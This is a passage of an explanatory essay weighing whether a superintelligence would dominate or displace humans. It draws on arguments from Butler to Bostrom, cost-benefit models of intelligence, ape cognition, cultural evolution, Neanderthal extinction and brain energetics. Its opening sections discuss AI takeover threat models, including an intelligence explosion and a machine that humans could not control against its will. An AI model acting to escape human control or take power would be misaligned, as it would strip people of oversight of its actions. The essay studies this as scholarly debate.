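# Would a superintelligence dominate the world and displace humans? The argument from the cost of intelligence

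## The claim that a superintelligence would take over, and the objection from cost

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for reaching goals. Many writers on artificial intelligence expect that such a mind would come to rule the world, much as humans came to rule over other animals. An old reply is that intelligence takes a lot of resources to run, that most living things do well with little of it, and that neither natural selection nor engineers would produce great intelligence without a strong reason. Much of the disagreement is about how useful more intelligence is, who benefits from it, and how many resources it requires.

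Two other words need fixing first. Power here means the ability to make things happen against the resistance of others, through resources, technology, allies or authority. Dominance means having enough power to decide what happens to everyone else. The claim then has four steps:

1. Humans dominate the other animals, and they do so through intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster.
2. Machines could come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
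3. Greater intelligence yields greater power.
4. A superintelligence would therefore dominate humans, and its goals, not theirs, would decide the future.

### Statements of the claim from 1863 to 2026

In *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler argued that people were building their own successors in "the supremacy of the earth". He wrote that engineers were giving machines a power of self-regulation that would one day serve them as intellect has served humans, and that in the course of ages humans would become "the inferior race". Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up the idea in a 1951 lecture that mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

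Butler had little evidence for the size of the gap except the pace of engineering. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, proposed a mechanism. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at such activities could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted the passage but doubted the condition, arguing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than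 humans are the tools of rabbits.

Later writers based the argument on a comparison with apes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes humans' dominant position to their cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom infers that the fate of humans would similarly depend on a superintelligence, except that humans get to make the first move. In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom says such a machine could "shape the future according to its preferences". The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". His book *Human Compatible* (2019), as quoted in a Cato Institute review, describes it as the problem of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines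 of substantially greater intelligence.

The AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also discuss gorillas in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite that book in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), where they compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They think the machines might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. Controlling one against its will would be like small children controlling an adult, so people could stop it only before it reached that level.

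Critics have questioned every step. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, then, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. This seems a sufficient answer to Kelly, but it assumes that the kinds of thinking humans do best made them dominant, a historical claim that needs its own evidence.

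The step from intelligence to power looks less secure. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis (2014) objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power, and offers elephants and mice as a counterexample. Davis also argues that even a very large intelligence would fall well short of omnipotence. A mind can affect the outside world only through the networks, factories, weapons or people it can reach. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, also report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant idea must still go through procurement and production.

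The goals of a superintelligence's owners, rather than its own, could decide the future. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls a superintelligence as separate risks. If a small group of people kept control of a superintelligence, it would make them dominant. Whether a machine would itself want to dominate anyone depends on what its makers select for.

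### The objection is two arguments

The objection from cost leaves most of these doubts aside. It consists of two arguments, which people often run together.

One objection is that intelligence uses scarce energy, materials and time that could go to something else, so it persists only where it brings in at least as much as it uses. The human brain, for example, takes about a fifth of the body's energy. If this is right, a superintelligence won't necessarily exist, or keep running, just because physics permits it.

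The other argument starts from the observation that the less intelligent do fine. Beetles are abundant, and people of modest intellect hold jobs and raise families, so the benefit of extra intelligence must often be small. This argument concerns the step from intelligence to power, whereas the argument from scarcity concerns whether anyone would build the machine. Either could hold without the other, since intelligence might be very expensive and still worth the money, or nearly free and make little difference.

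*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of the argument from scarcity. Its author suspects that every gain in intelligence raises the cost of the next. If so, a perfectly rational machine might do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already has, or to spend its resources on something else, such as better sensors. Parts of the post are out of date. The author asks why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter replied that one had since done so.

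In the comments, one reader pointed out that only a few tens of species have developed intelligence and concluded that being highly intelligent is "very rarely worth it", but called this evidence weak because it matters what a mind is made of. Another answered that evolution was never directed at intelligence. It preserves whatever perpetuates the genome, and it typically retains "just enough" of a trait to justify the energy it uses. Engineers have also built things that evolution never produced, such as the atomic bomb and the Saturn V rocket. This reader argued that one would need a case of severe selection for intelligence to learn from evolution what designers who want intelligence could achieve.

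That answer refutes the simple inference from the rarity of clever animals, but it is a weaker reply to the objector's next point, that nobody will build a machine whose goal is to become as intelligent as possible. The other reader disagreed, saying they would build one. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would make itself only as intelligent as it judged best for making paperclips. Similarly, most buyers want their accounts done or their drugs discovered, and intelligence is one of several things that might help.

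The two readers also had different costs in mind. The defender of design observed that engineers can copy a finished design indefinitely, however much energy it took to find. The objector replied that the ongoing cost of being intelligent was the one that mattered. Both costs are real. The development cost is spread over all the copies and can become trivial for each of them, but every copy adds its own running cost.

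Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes a stronger case for the objection than its supporters in that thread did, although Yudkowsky does not believe it. If each equal step in performance on most interesting tasks took exponentially more computing power, millions of copies of John von Neumann, the mathematician Yudkowsky uses to mark the upper end of human ability, would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Humans would remain the cheaper source of skilled thinking, and chip makers would have too little incentive to build new factories. Yudkowsky calls this outcome the "intelligence fizzle". Yudkowsky's main evidence against it is that human ancestors did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*. This counts against the idea that hardware must always grow exponentially, but it is weak evidence about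 what extra hardware alone would bring because, as Yudkowsky grants, most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how their brains work rather than in their size.

### The rule behind the objection

Both arguments rest on the economic rule that a trait grows until its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost. The marginal benefit is what one more unit of the trait brings in, and the marginal cost is what that unit costs. The trait grows as long as another unit brings in more than it costs, and stops when any further unit would bring in less.

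Yudkowsky argues that a species near equilibrium divides energy within the body much as a rational investor divides money. The investor moves money from worse investments to better ones until the last dollar earns about the same everywhere. In the species, one more unit of energy should add about as much to reproduction whether it goes to the brain or to the immune system. If energy added much more in the immune system, selection would favour animals with smaller brains and better defences.

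For example, suppose that each unit of intelligence costs 1 and that *x* units give a total benefit of 10√*x*. The square root gives diminishing returns, so doubling the benefit takes four times the intelligence. The marginal benefit is the slope of the benefit curve, 5/√*x*. It equals the marginal cost of 1 when √*x* is 5, so the best level is *x* = 25. At that level the benefit is 50 and the cost is 25, which leaves a net gain of 25.

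If the unit cost halves, the best level of intelligence is where 5/√*x* equals ½, so √*x* is 10 and *x* = 100. This is four times the previous best level.

| Level of intelligence (*x*) | Benefit (10√*x*) | Net gain at a unit cost of 1 | Net gain at a unit cost of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 49 | 70 | 21 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

At the higher price, a mind at level 100 only breaks even, so that much intelligence is not worth having. At the lower price, no other level does better. The objection therefore depends on the price of intelligence, which can change. Total spending also rises in this example, from 25 to 50, even though each unit is cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in human ancestry, where brains grew larger and used more energy in total as they became more energy-efficient.

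The table also shows why less intelligent creatures can do fine. At a unit cost of 1, a creature at level 16 has about a third less intelligence than the best level but only 4% less net gain, 24 against 25. Differences near the best level are usually small because the last few units add barely more than they cost. We would therefore roughly expect somewhat less intelligent creatures to get along well wherever the rule has had time to operate. Their doing so is poor evidence about how they would fare against a rival whose unit cost is different. If computing becomes cheaper and brain tissue does not, the creature still gains 24, while a machine at level 100 gains 50. If they compete for the same land or work, that gap could matter much more than the fact that 24 used to be enough.

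All of this depends on the shape of the benefit curve, which was chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Real curves may bend much sooner.

The square root is only an illustration, and the benefit may level off much earlier. In Yudkowsky's example, if a room is already as bright as its owner likes, cheaper bulbs reduce the bill but don't change the amount of light. Similarly, a hunter who already outwits every deer gains nothing from being smarter, so a more efficient brain would evolve to be smaller. The logarithmic returns of the "intelligence fizzle" fall between the square root and a benefit that stops rising. With a benefit of 10 ln *x*, halving the unit cost moves the best level from 10 to 20, but the benefit rises only from about 23 to about 30.

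How much intelligence is worth having depends on the stakes as much as on the cost. If the benefit in the example were 20√*x*, the best level would be 100 even at the original cost. One commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* gives the example of a control program that needs a kilowatt of computing and improves efficiency by 5%. The program would be well worth running in a power station, but not in a robot vacuum cleaner, which draws only a few watts.

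### Selection and design, dominance and displacement

The kind of benefit also matters. Natural selection spreads inherited traits whose bearers leave more copies of themselves, while a designer chooses a system's traits for a purpose. Von Neumann, as Yudkowsky notes, had one child, so his intelligence did little to spread his genes, however valuable it was to mathematics. Companies or governments that could commission such a mind would judge it by how well it served their purposes. Designers can also work for years on something that is useless until it is finished, whereas under natural selection each intermediate form has to survive and reproduce.

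The contrast has limits, because designers run out of money and customers choose among their products. Butler had already suggested that usefulness to man plays the same role for machines as natural selection does for animals. A machine more intelligent than its users need may fail in the market, like any other product that costs too much.

Dominance differs from displacement, which means losing territory, work, influence or numbers to a rival, with or without coming under its rule. Butler imagined dominance with hardly any displacement. People would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would continue to exist and even improve, because the machines would need them for feeding, repairs and help with reproduction. Displacement can also happen without dominance, as when horses lost most of their work to engines.

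The difference between dominance and displacement affects how much the objection from cost can prove. The less intelligent do fine, which is some evidence that humans would not be displaced but very little evidence that they would not be dominated. A well-fed dog does fine, for example, even though its owner decides whether it may breed. And even if great intelligence turned out to be too expensive, cheap machines of moderate ability could still displace people by taking their work.

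Readers can test the claim and the objection on real cases by asking three questions about each case. Did intelligence bring power, or did the winners' power come from something else they had? Who supplied the resources that the intelligence required, and what did they get in return? Did the process, whether natural selection or design, favour more intelligence?

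## How humans came to dominate other animals and replaced the Neanderthals

The takeover claim rests mainly on one case, the rise of humans over other animals. Almost everyone agrees that humans are dominant, but there is disagreement about how much of that dominance came from intelligence. The answer depends partly on when humans became dominant.

### The size and age of human dominance

Ecologists often compare species by biomass, the total weight of their living members. Humans make up 36% of the world's mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Dogs alone weigh about as much as all the wild mammals on land. The human figure is 7.95 billion people multiplied by an average weight of 50 kilograms. The wild figure is much rougher, because researchers have global population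 reports for only about 6% of land mammal species and estimate the rest with a statistical model. Even so, Our World in Data expects an error of a few percentage points at most.

A species can have a large biomass without having power. Cattle make up 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than people do, but people decide how many cattle there are and what happens to them, so the number of cattle is evidence of human dominance. Milo (2025) instead measures movement, multiplying the weight of animals by the distance they travel. By this measure, human walking alone is about six times the movement of all wild birds, wild land mammals and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined, and human movement of every kind is about 40 times theirs.

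Much of humans' dominance over other mammals is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. According to the Weizmann Institute's summary of the work, humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million. Over that period, people gained fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and more productive crops, which put far more energy into raising humans and livestock than wild animals ever had. Intelligence may have made these gains possible, but it stayed about the same over those 170 years, so a change in intelligence can't explain the rise.

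People began to transform the animal world long before they farmed. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived the last 50,000 years or so. Australia lost every land species above 50 kilograms, mostly between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. The losses in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar's large animals disappeared about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's about 600 years ago.

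Svenning and colleagues argue that humans were the main cause of the extinctions, which happened at widely different times in different places and affected almost only large animals. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe and produced no such pattern. Relatives of the elephant, for example, had lived in Europe continuously through about 18 million years of changing climate before they vanished. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, an earlier global comparison, found uniformly high losses wherever *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. Losses were lowest in Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans all along.

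*Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* disputes this for North America. *Destructive by nature?* notes that archaeologists have found few sites that link people to the remains of these animals. In Africa, the largest plant-eaters began to decline about 4 million years ago, well before anyone could hunt them effectively, according to *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*. The worldwide pattern still seems very hard to explain without humans, although climate probably mattered in some regions.

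If humans caused the extinctions, foragers with spears and fire were able to wipe out most of the largest animals on several continents. This supports the takeover claim, since humans have long had this ability and no other species did. But the hunters didn't need a plan, because large animals breed so slowly that killing slightly more each year than were born would eventually drive them extinct without the hunters noticing.

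### What toddlers and chimpanzees can do

The usual explanation for human success is that people are smarter than other animals. Human brains are about three times as large as those of great apes. If a larger brain improved every kind of thinking, humans should outdo apes on every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but had not started school or learned to read.

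Each participant completed 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a reward after its hiding place moved, or using a stick to fetch something out of reach. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, using a person's cues to find a hidden reward, and working out what someone was trying and failing to do.

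On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the two ape species 33% to 36%. The chimpanzees were better than the children at some physical tasks, including combining quantities and using a stick. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans start out unusually good at learning from other people, rather than with more intelligence of every kind, and that most of their other advantages come later, from what others teach them.

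Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such comparisons between apes and children are unfair to the apes. Experimenters tested the apes in cages and the children outside them. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things, while most of the apes had grown up in institutions or sanctuaries. In an earlier pointing experiment, the only two apes raised in a human cultural environment did about as well as the children. The apes and children also differed in age, since the apes in the 2007 experiment were 3 to 21 years old.

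These are serious problems for the social result, and upbringing could account for much of the children's lead. They matter less for the physical result, where the apes did well despite their disadvantages. But that result has its own weakness. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons, whose scores were largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens also scored about as well as apes in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. If ravens and chimpanzees get similar scores, the battery can't be very sensitive to brain size. It may also miss kinds of reasoning that only older children and adults develop. An adult engineer is better than a chimpanzee at physical problems, but we can't tell from a test of toddlers how much of that advantage comes from a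 maturing brain and how much from school.

### Knowledge that no individual could invent

Adults stranded without local knowledge provide a different kind of evidence. In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. The expedition had a select crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on that island for almost a thousand years. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes what living there required, including boots with waterproof double stitching, lamps that burned seal fat and harpoons with detachable heads. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the island, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage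 dog sleds, and survived two winters with his crew.

Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik and about two years to work out how to survive there. But there were well over a hundred of them, and the Netsilik lived in small groups because the land could not feed large ones, so even skilled hunters might have struggled to keep that many men alive.

Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861 in a party of four. Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* recounts how the men ran out of food on the way back and tried to live as the local Aboriginal people, the Yandruwandha, did. They travelled along a creek but never worked out how to catch its fish. They saw people making bread from a fern called nardoo and made their own. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, so the men starved even though they ate plenty of it. The Yandruwandha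 roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food less toxic, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Local people could lose such knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required burying the dead with their belongings. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but couldn't make them. For about 40 years they caught few fish, though fish were plentiful, and they couldn't hunt caribou. Their population fell. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools, and the population grew again. Boyd and colleagues see this as evidence that intelligence alone couldn't replace what the dead had known, even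 when people knew a solution existed.

Anthropologists call the process that produces such knowledge cumulative culture. People improve on what they learned from others, and over many generations the results go beyond what anyone could invent alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* uses the common term "ratchet effect" for the way each generation starts where the last one stopped.

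Copying by itself doesn't have this effect. Suppose that finding out which food is safe has a benefit of 10, minus 4 for the time and danger involved, so that everyone who learns alone gains 6. A copier avoids the time and danger, and gains 10 if the habit still suits the place and 0 if conditions have changed. While copiers are rare, almost everything they copy is up to date, so they do better than the learners and become more common. As a result, they copy more from one another, and more of their habits are out of date. Their advantage ends when only 60% of what they copy still works, because they then also gain 6 on average, and the population is no better off than if nobody had copied. Henrich and McElreath describe a mathematical proof of this result by Alan Rogers. Copying does raise the average gain if it makes learning faster or safer for everyone, or if it lets people build up skills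 that no one could acquire alone in a lifetime.

People can improve a practice without understanding why it works. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews laboratory experiments in which chains of volunteers passed on paper airplanes, baskets or solutions to problems. The results improved even when the volunteers had no accurate idea of what made them work, as long as they copied the successful versions. Improvement was also more likely in larger groups and in groups that were in partial contact with one another. This fits a model by Henrich in which a small, isolated population gradually loses its more difficult skills, as seems to have happened in Tasmania after the sea cut it off from mainland Australia.

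There are hints of accumulation in other animals. Bighorn sheep that people moved into areas where the species had disappeared didn't migrate at first, but over several generations they became better at following fresh grass uphill. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* treats this as tentative evidence and describes human accumulation as unprecedented.

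The main opponents of this view, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, think people succeed in new places because they can reason about cause and effect and improvise tools and traps. In their view, learning from others mostly makes the necessary information easier to get. The explorers' deaths are strong evidence that such reasoning isn't enough, but they are no evidence that it is unnecessary, since chimpanzees who spent two winters with the Netsilik would not have learned to drive a dog sled. Boyd and colleagues themselves think the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning. It seems most likely that intelligence allowed people to use and extend a stock of knowledge, and that this knowledge gave them most of their power.

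A brilliant AI that had to work everything out from scratch might do no better than Franklin. But a machine can start with everything people have written down, and it can pass on what it learns without years of teaching. A comment in *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, suggests that if better transmission of culture made humans powerful, then machines with more bandwidth, better storage and better retrieval should be very powerful too. The cultural explanation therefore makes the cleverness of any single mind less important, but it doesn't refute the takeover claim.

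### Davis's elephant and the possibility of a threshold

Bostrom attributes human power to a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain. Davis objects that a much larger increase earlier in the evolution leading to humans brought no such power. Bostrom also expects that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to mice. Davis replies that an elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice.

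Brain weight is a poor measure of intelligence because large bodies need large brains for routine work such as controlling muscles and processing touch. Biologists instead use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with what is usual for its body size. Humans have brains about 7.5 times as large as expected, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 times and oxen half as large, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. In most mammals, neurons get bigger and sparser as the brain grows, which slows communication between them, but primate neurons stay small and closely packed. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 45 kilograms.

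The number of neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of the planning and reasoning, probably tracks intelligence better than brain weight. In 2014, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the neurons in an African elephant's brain. It had about 257 billion, three times the human number, but nearly all were in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The figures below include that count and others from Herculano-Houzel's group for humans and mice. The pilot whale figure is a count by Mortensen and colleagues (2014), and the chimpanzee figure is an estimate based on Collins and colleagues' 2016 count of one half of a cortex.

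| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 14 million |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 7 billion |
| African elephant | about 5 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1.4 kg | 16 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3 kg | 37 billion |

Across mammals, the number of cortical neurons is a bad predictor of power, and Davis seems to be right that a large increase need not bring any. Humans have about three times as many cortical neurons as elephants, which might explain why elephants don't rule over humans. But elephants have about 400 times as many as mice, and they have no control over mice beyond what their weight gives them. Pilot whales have more than twice as many as humans and no technology, though they also lack hands and can't light fires under water. The counts come from different methods and the whale figure may be too high, but it would have to be very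 wrong to change this conclusion.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that machines could open up much larger gaps than the one between elephants and mice. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had remarked that speed only saves time. MIRI answers that saving time is the kind of advantage Bostrom worries about, and that a person who took modern technology back a thousand years might well come to dominate. MIRI also admits that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, the limit could be construction rather than thought. This is a good reply about the size of the gap, but it doesn't explain why a 400-fold gap gave elephants no advantage.

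A commenter in *Superintelligence 8* suggests that human intelligence is only a little above the level at which a species can accumulate knowledge over generations. Below that level, more brainpower helps an animal find food or avoid predators, but each generation starts again from about the same place. Just above it, knowledge builds up, and a small difference in brains leads to an enormous difference in power. This would explain both of Davis's facts, that brains grew for a long time without much effect and that a later, small increase had a huge effect. It also fits the fact that people had brains of modern size for well over 100,000 years before they had farms.

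It is less clear why so few species crossed the threshold. Boyd and Richerson have suggested that the ability to copy complex skills accurately is of very little use in a species that has no complex skills to copy. The first individuals with this ability would bear the burden of a larger brain and gain almost nothing from it. If so, natural selection may not have favoured more intelligence in many species that would eventually have benefited greatly from it.

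One could argue that there is no further threshold above humans. The earlier threshold was the ability to accumulate knowledge, which humans already have. A machine might accumulate knowledge faster, but people could study its results, whereas a mouse could never study ours. On this view, a superintelligence would be more like a very advanced country than a different kind of creature.

But there is at least one plausible candidate for a second threshold. Human culture has improved tools, crops and medicines enormously, while the brain has stayed much the same. Machines could accumulate improvements to their own minds, with each improvement helping them make the next. This is the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion. Evidence from animals can't settle whether this would matter as much as the first threshold did, because only one lineage ever got far past that one. The lack of warning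 signs is only weak evidence against a second threshold, since an observer of apes three million years ago would have had little reason to expect cities.

### The replacement of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals, like our ancestors, had hands, fire and stone tools. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and hunted large animals. Their brains averaged roughly 1,400 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, at least as large as ours. If intelligence explains why our ancestors replaced them, the difference in intelligence can't have come from brain size.

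According to radiocarbon dates collected by Higham and colleagues (2014), Neanderthals disappeared from Europe between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans there for 2,600 to 5,400 years. Later finds suggest that modern humans arrived earlier in some places. Bones from Ranis in Germany, for example, show that they had reached northern Europe by about 45,000 years ago. The two groups also had children together, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 1% to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Iasi and colleagues (2024) compared ancient and modern genomes and dated most of this interbreeding to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

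One explanation is that there were too few Neanderthals. The parents of a Neanderthal woman from the Altai mountains in Siberia were about as closely related as half-siblings. Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals for 10,000 years, with no competition from modern humans and no difference in ability. Inbreeding alone was likely to drive only the smallest population to extinction. When they added the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population, groups of up to 1,000 could die out if no more than a quarter of the women gave birth in a given year. When they also included random fluctuations in births, deaths and sex ratios, populations of every size they tried could die out.

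This shows that the Neanderthals' small numbers could have been enough to cause their extinction, but it doesn't explain the timing. They had survived in small numbers for a very long time, and they disappeared within a few thousand years of our ancestors' arrival. Modern humans may have made extinction more likely just by occupying the land between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another.

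Kolodny and Feldman (2017) offer an explanation that includes the arrival of modern humans but doesn't require them to have had any advantage over the Neanderthals. In their model, both species live in small bands. When a band dies out, another takes its place, and neither species is more likely to succeed. The only difference is that new bands of modern humans keep coming from Africa, while no new Neanderthal bands arrive from elsewhere.

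In a simplified version of the model, there is room for 100 bands. If none has an advantage, each has a 1% chance that its descendants will eventually occupy every place, so a single band of newcomers will almost certainly fail. But if 300 bands arrive one after another, each with a separate 1% chance, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so at least one will probably succeed. Kolodny and Feldman present their model as a null hypothesis, an explanation to rule out before assuming that modern humans were superior. They found that it could produce the replacement under a wide range of conditions.

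Other models give modern humans an advantage, though not necessarily greater intelligence. In the model of Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), population growth and cultural development reinforce each other. A smaller group of modern humans could drive out a larger group of Neanderthals if it arrived with a sufficiently richer culture, even if both species were equally good at learning. Timmermann (2020) simulated the spread of both species across a changing ice-age landscape and got a realistic extinction only when modern humans were better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate change and interbreeding had much smaller effects. This is evidence against pure chance, but modern humans could have exploited food better because of better tools, wider trade or greater intelligence, and the simulation doesn't distinguish between these causes.

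Some direct evidence suggests that modern human and Neanderthal brains differed. Modern human infants develop a rounder braincase in their first year or so, and Neanderthal infants apparently did not. Pinson and colleagues (2022) studied the gene *TKTL1*. The version that nearly all living people carry produces a protein that differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. In mice, ferrets and human brain tissue grown in the laboratory, the modern version led to more of the cells that produce neurons in the cortex. The researchers inferred that modern humans had more neurons in the front of the brain than Neanderthals did. Herai and colleagues (2023) replied that a few living people carry the Neanderthal version. Nobody has reported that these people think differently, and an effect on cells in the laboratory does not establish an effect on hunting or planning.

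More recent work has mostly strengthened the case that Neanderthals were few and isolated. Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that the Neanderthal population was about 20% smaller than geneticists had thought, because earlier estimates had mistaken some DNA from modern humans for Neanderthal diversity. In the same year, Slimak and colleagues described "Thorin", a late Neanderthal from a cave in southern France. Thorin's group had apparently exchanged no genes with other known Neanderthals for about 50,000 years, even though some of them lived within a couple of weeks' walk. Such a group would suffer from inbreeding and, under Henrich's model, would also struggle to keep difficult skills, so low numbers and a poorer culture may be parts of the same explanation.

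In 2025, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini modeled the Neanderthals' disappearance as absorption. In their model, small groups of modern humans keep joining the Neanderthals and having children with them, until almost no Neanderthal ancestry is left after 10,000 to 30,000 years. But the two populations seem to have overlapped in Europe for about 5,000 years, so absorption was probably only part of what happened there.

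The evidence is consistent with a difference in intelligence but can be explained without one. Anyone who cites the Neanderthals as proof that intelligence leads to power has to show that modern humans were smarter, and the best evidence for that is a rounder skull and a disputed gene. If anything, the case suggests that numbers, contact between groups and a steady supply of newcomers can produce outcomes that people usually credit to intelligence.

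But this isn't reassuring about AI, because a rival of roughly equal ability may be able to replace a population just by being more numerous, and software is much easier to multiply than bands of foragers. Modern humans displaced the Neanderthals over about 200 generations, and there is no sign that they ever ruled over the Neanderthals or set out to remove them.

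## What larger brains cost: guppies bred for brain size

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, according to *Neuroscience of Behavior*. That is about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, which *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* compares to a small light bulb. Most of this energy maintains the electrical charges that neurons need to fire. The brain uses it even when a person is sitting still, so an animal can't save much energy by thinking only when it has to.

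Children's brains use an even larger share of the body's energy. *From fossils to mind* reports that a child's brain takes over 60% of the body's resting metabolism while the connections between neurons are forming fastest. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) links this to the slow growth of human children, because the brain takes glucose that the rest of the body could use. A brain becomes fully useful only after it has grown, so someone else has to supply its energy until then, which in humans means parents and other relatives.

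A brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. Humans have about 90 billion neurons, and each billion uses between 4 and 5 kilocalories a day on average, so a brain with twice as many would need about 400 more kilocalories a day. But energy use per neuron differs greatly between brain regions. The human cerebellum has roughly 80% of the neurons and uses about 10% of the brain's energy, while the cortex has about 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60%, so a neuron in the cortex uses roughly 24 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. This may be how elephants can sustain more neurons than humans, since nearly all of theirs are in the cerebellum.

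### Where the energy comes from

Early measurements suggested that humans at rest use about as much energy per kilogram of body mass as chimpanzees do, despite having much larger brains. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that another organ that uses a lot of energy must have shrunk to compensate. They thought it was the gut, which is smaller in humans than in a typical primate of our size. Meat, tubers and cooked food are easier to digest than leaves, so our ancestors could manage with a smaller gut and use the energy saved for the brain. Other researchers have since extended this "expensive-tissue hypothesis" to other trade-offs, such as having fewer young or having them later.

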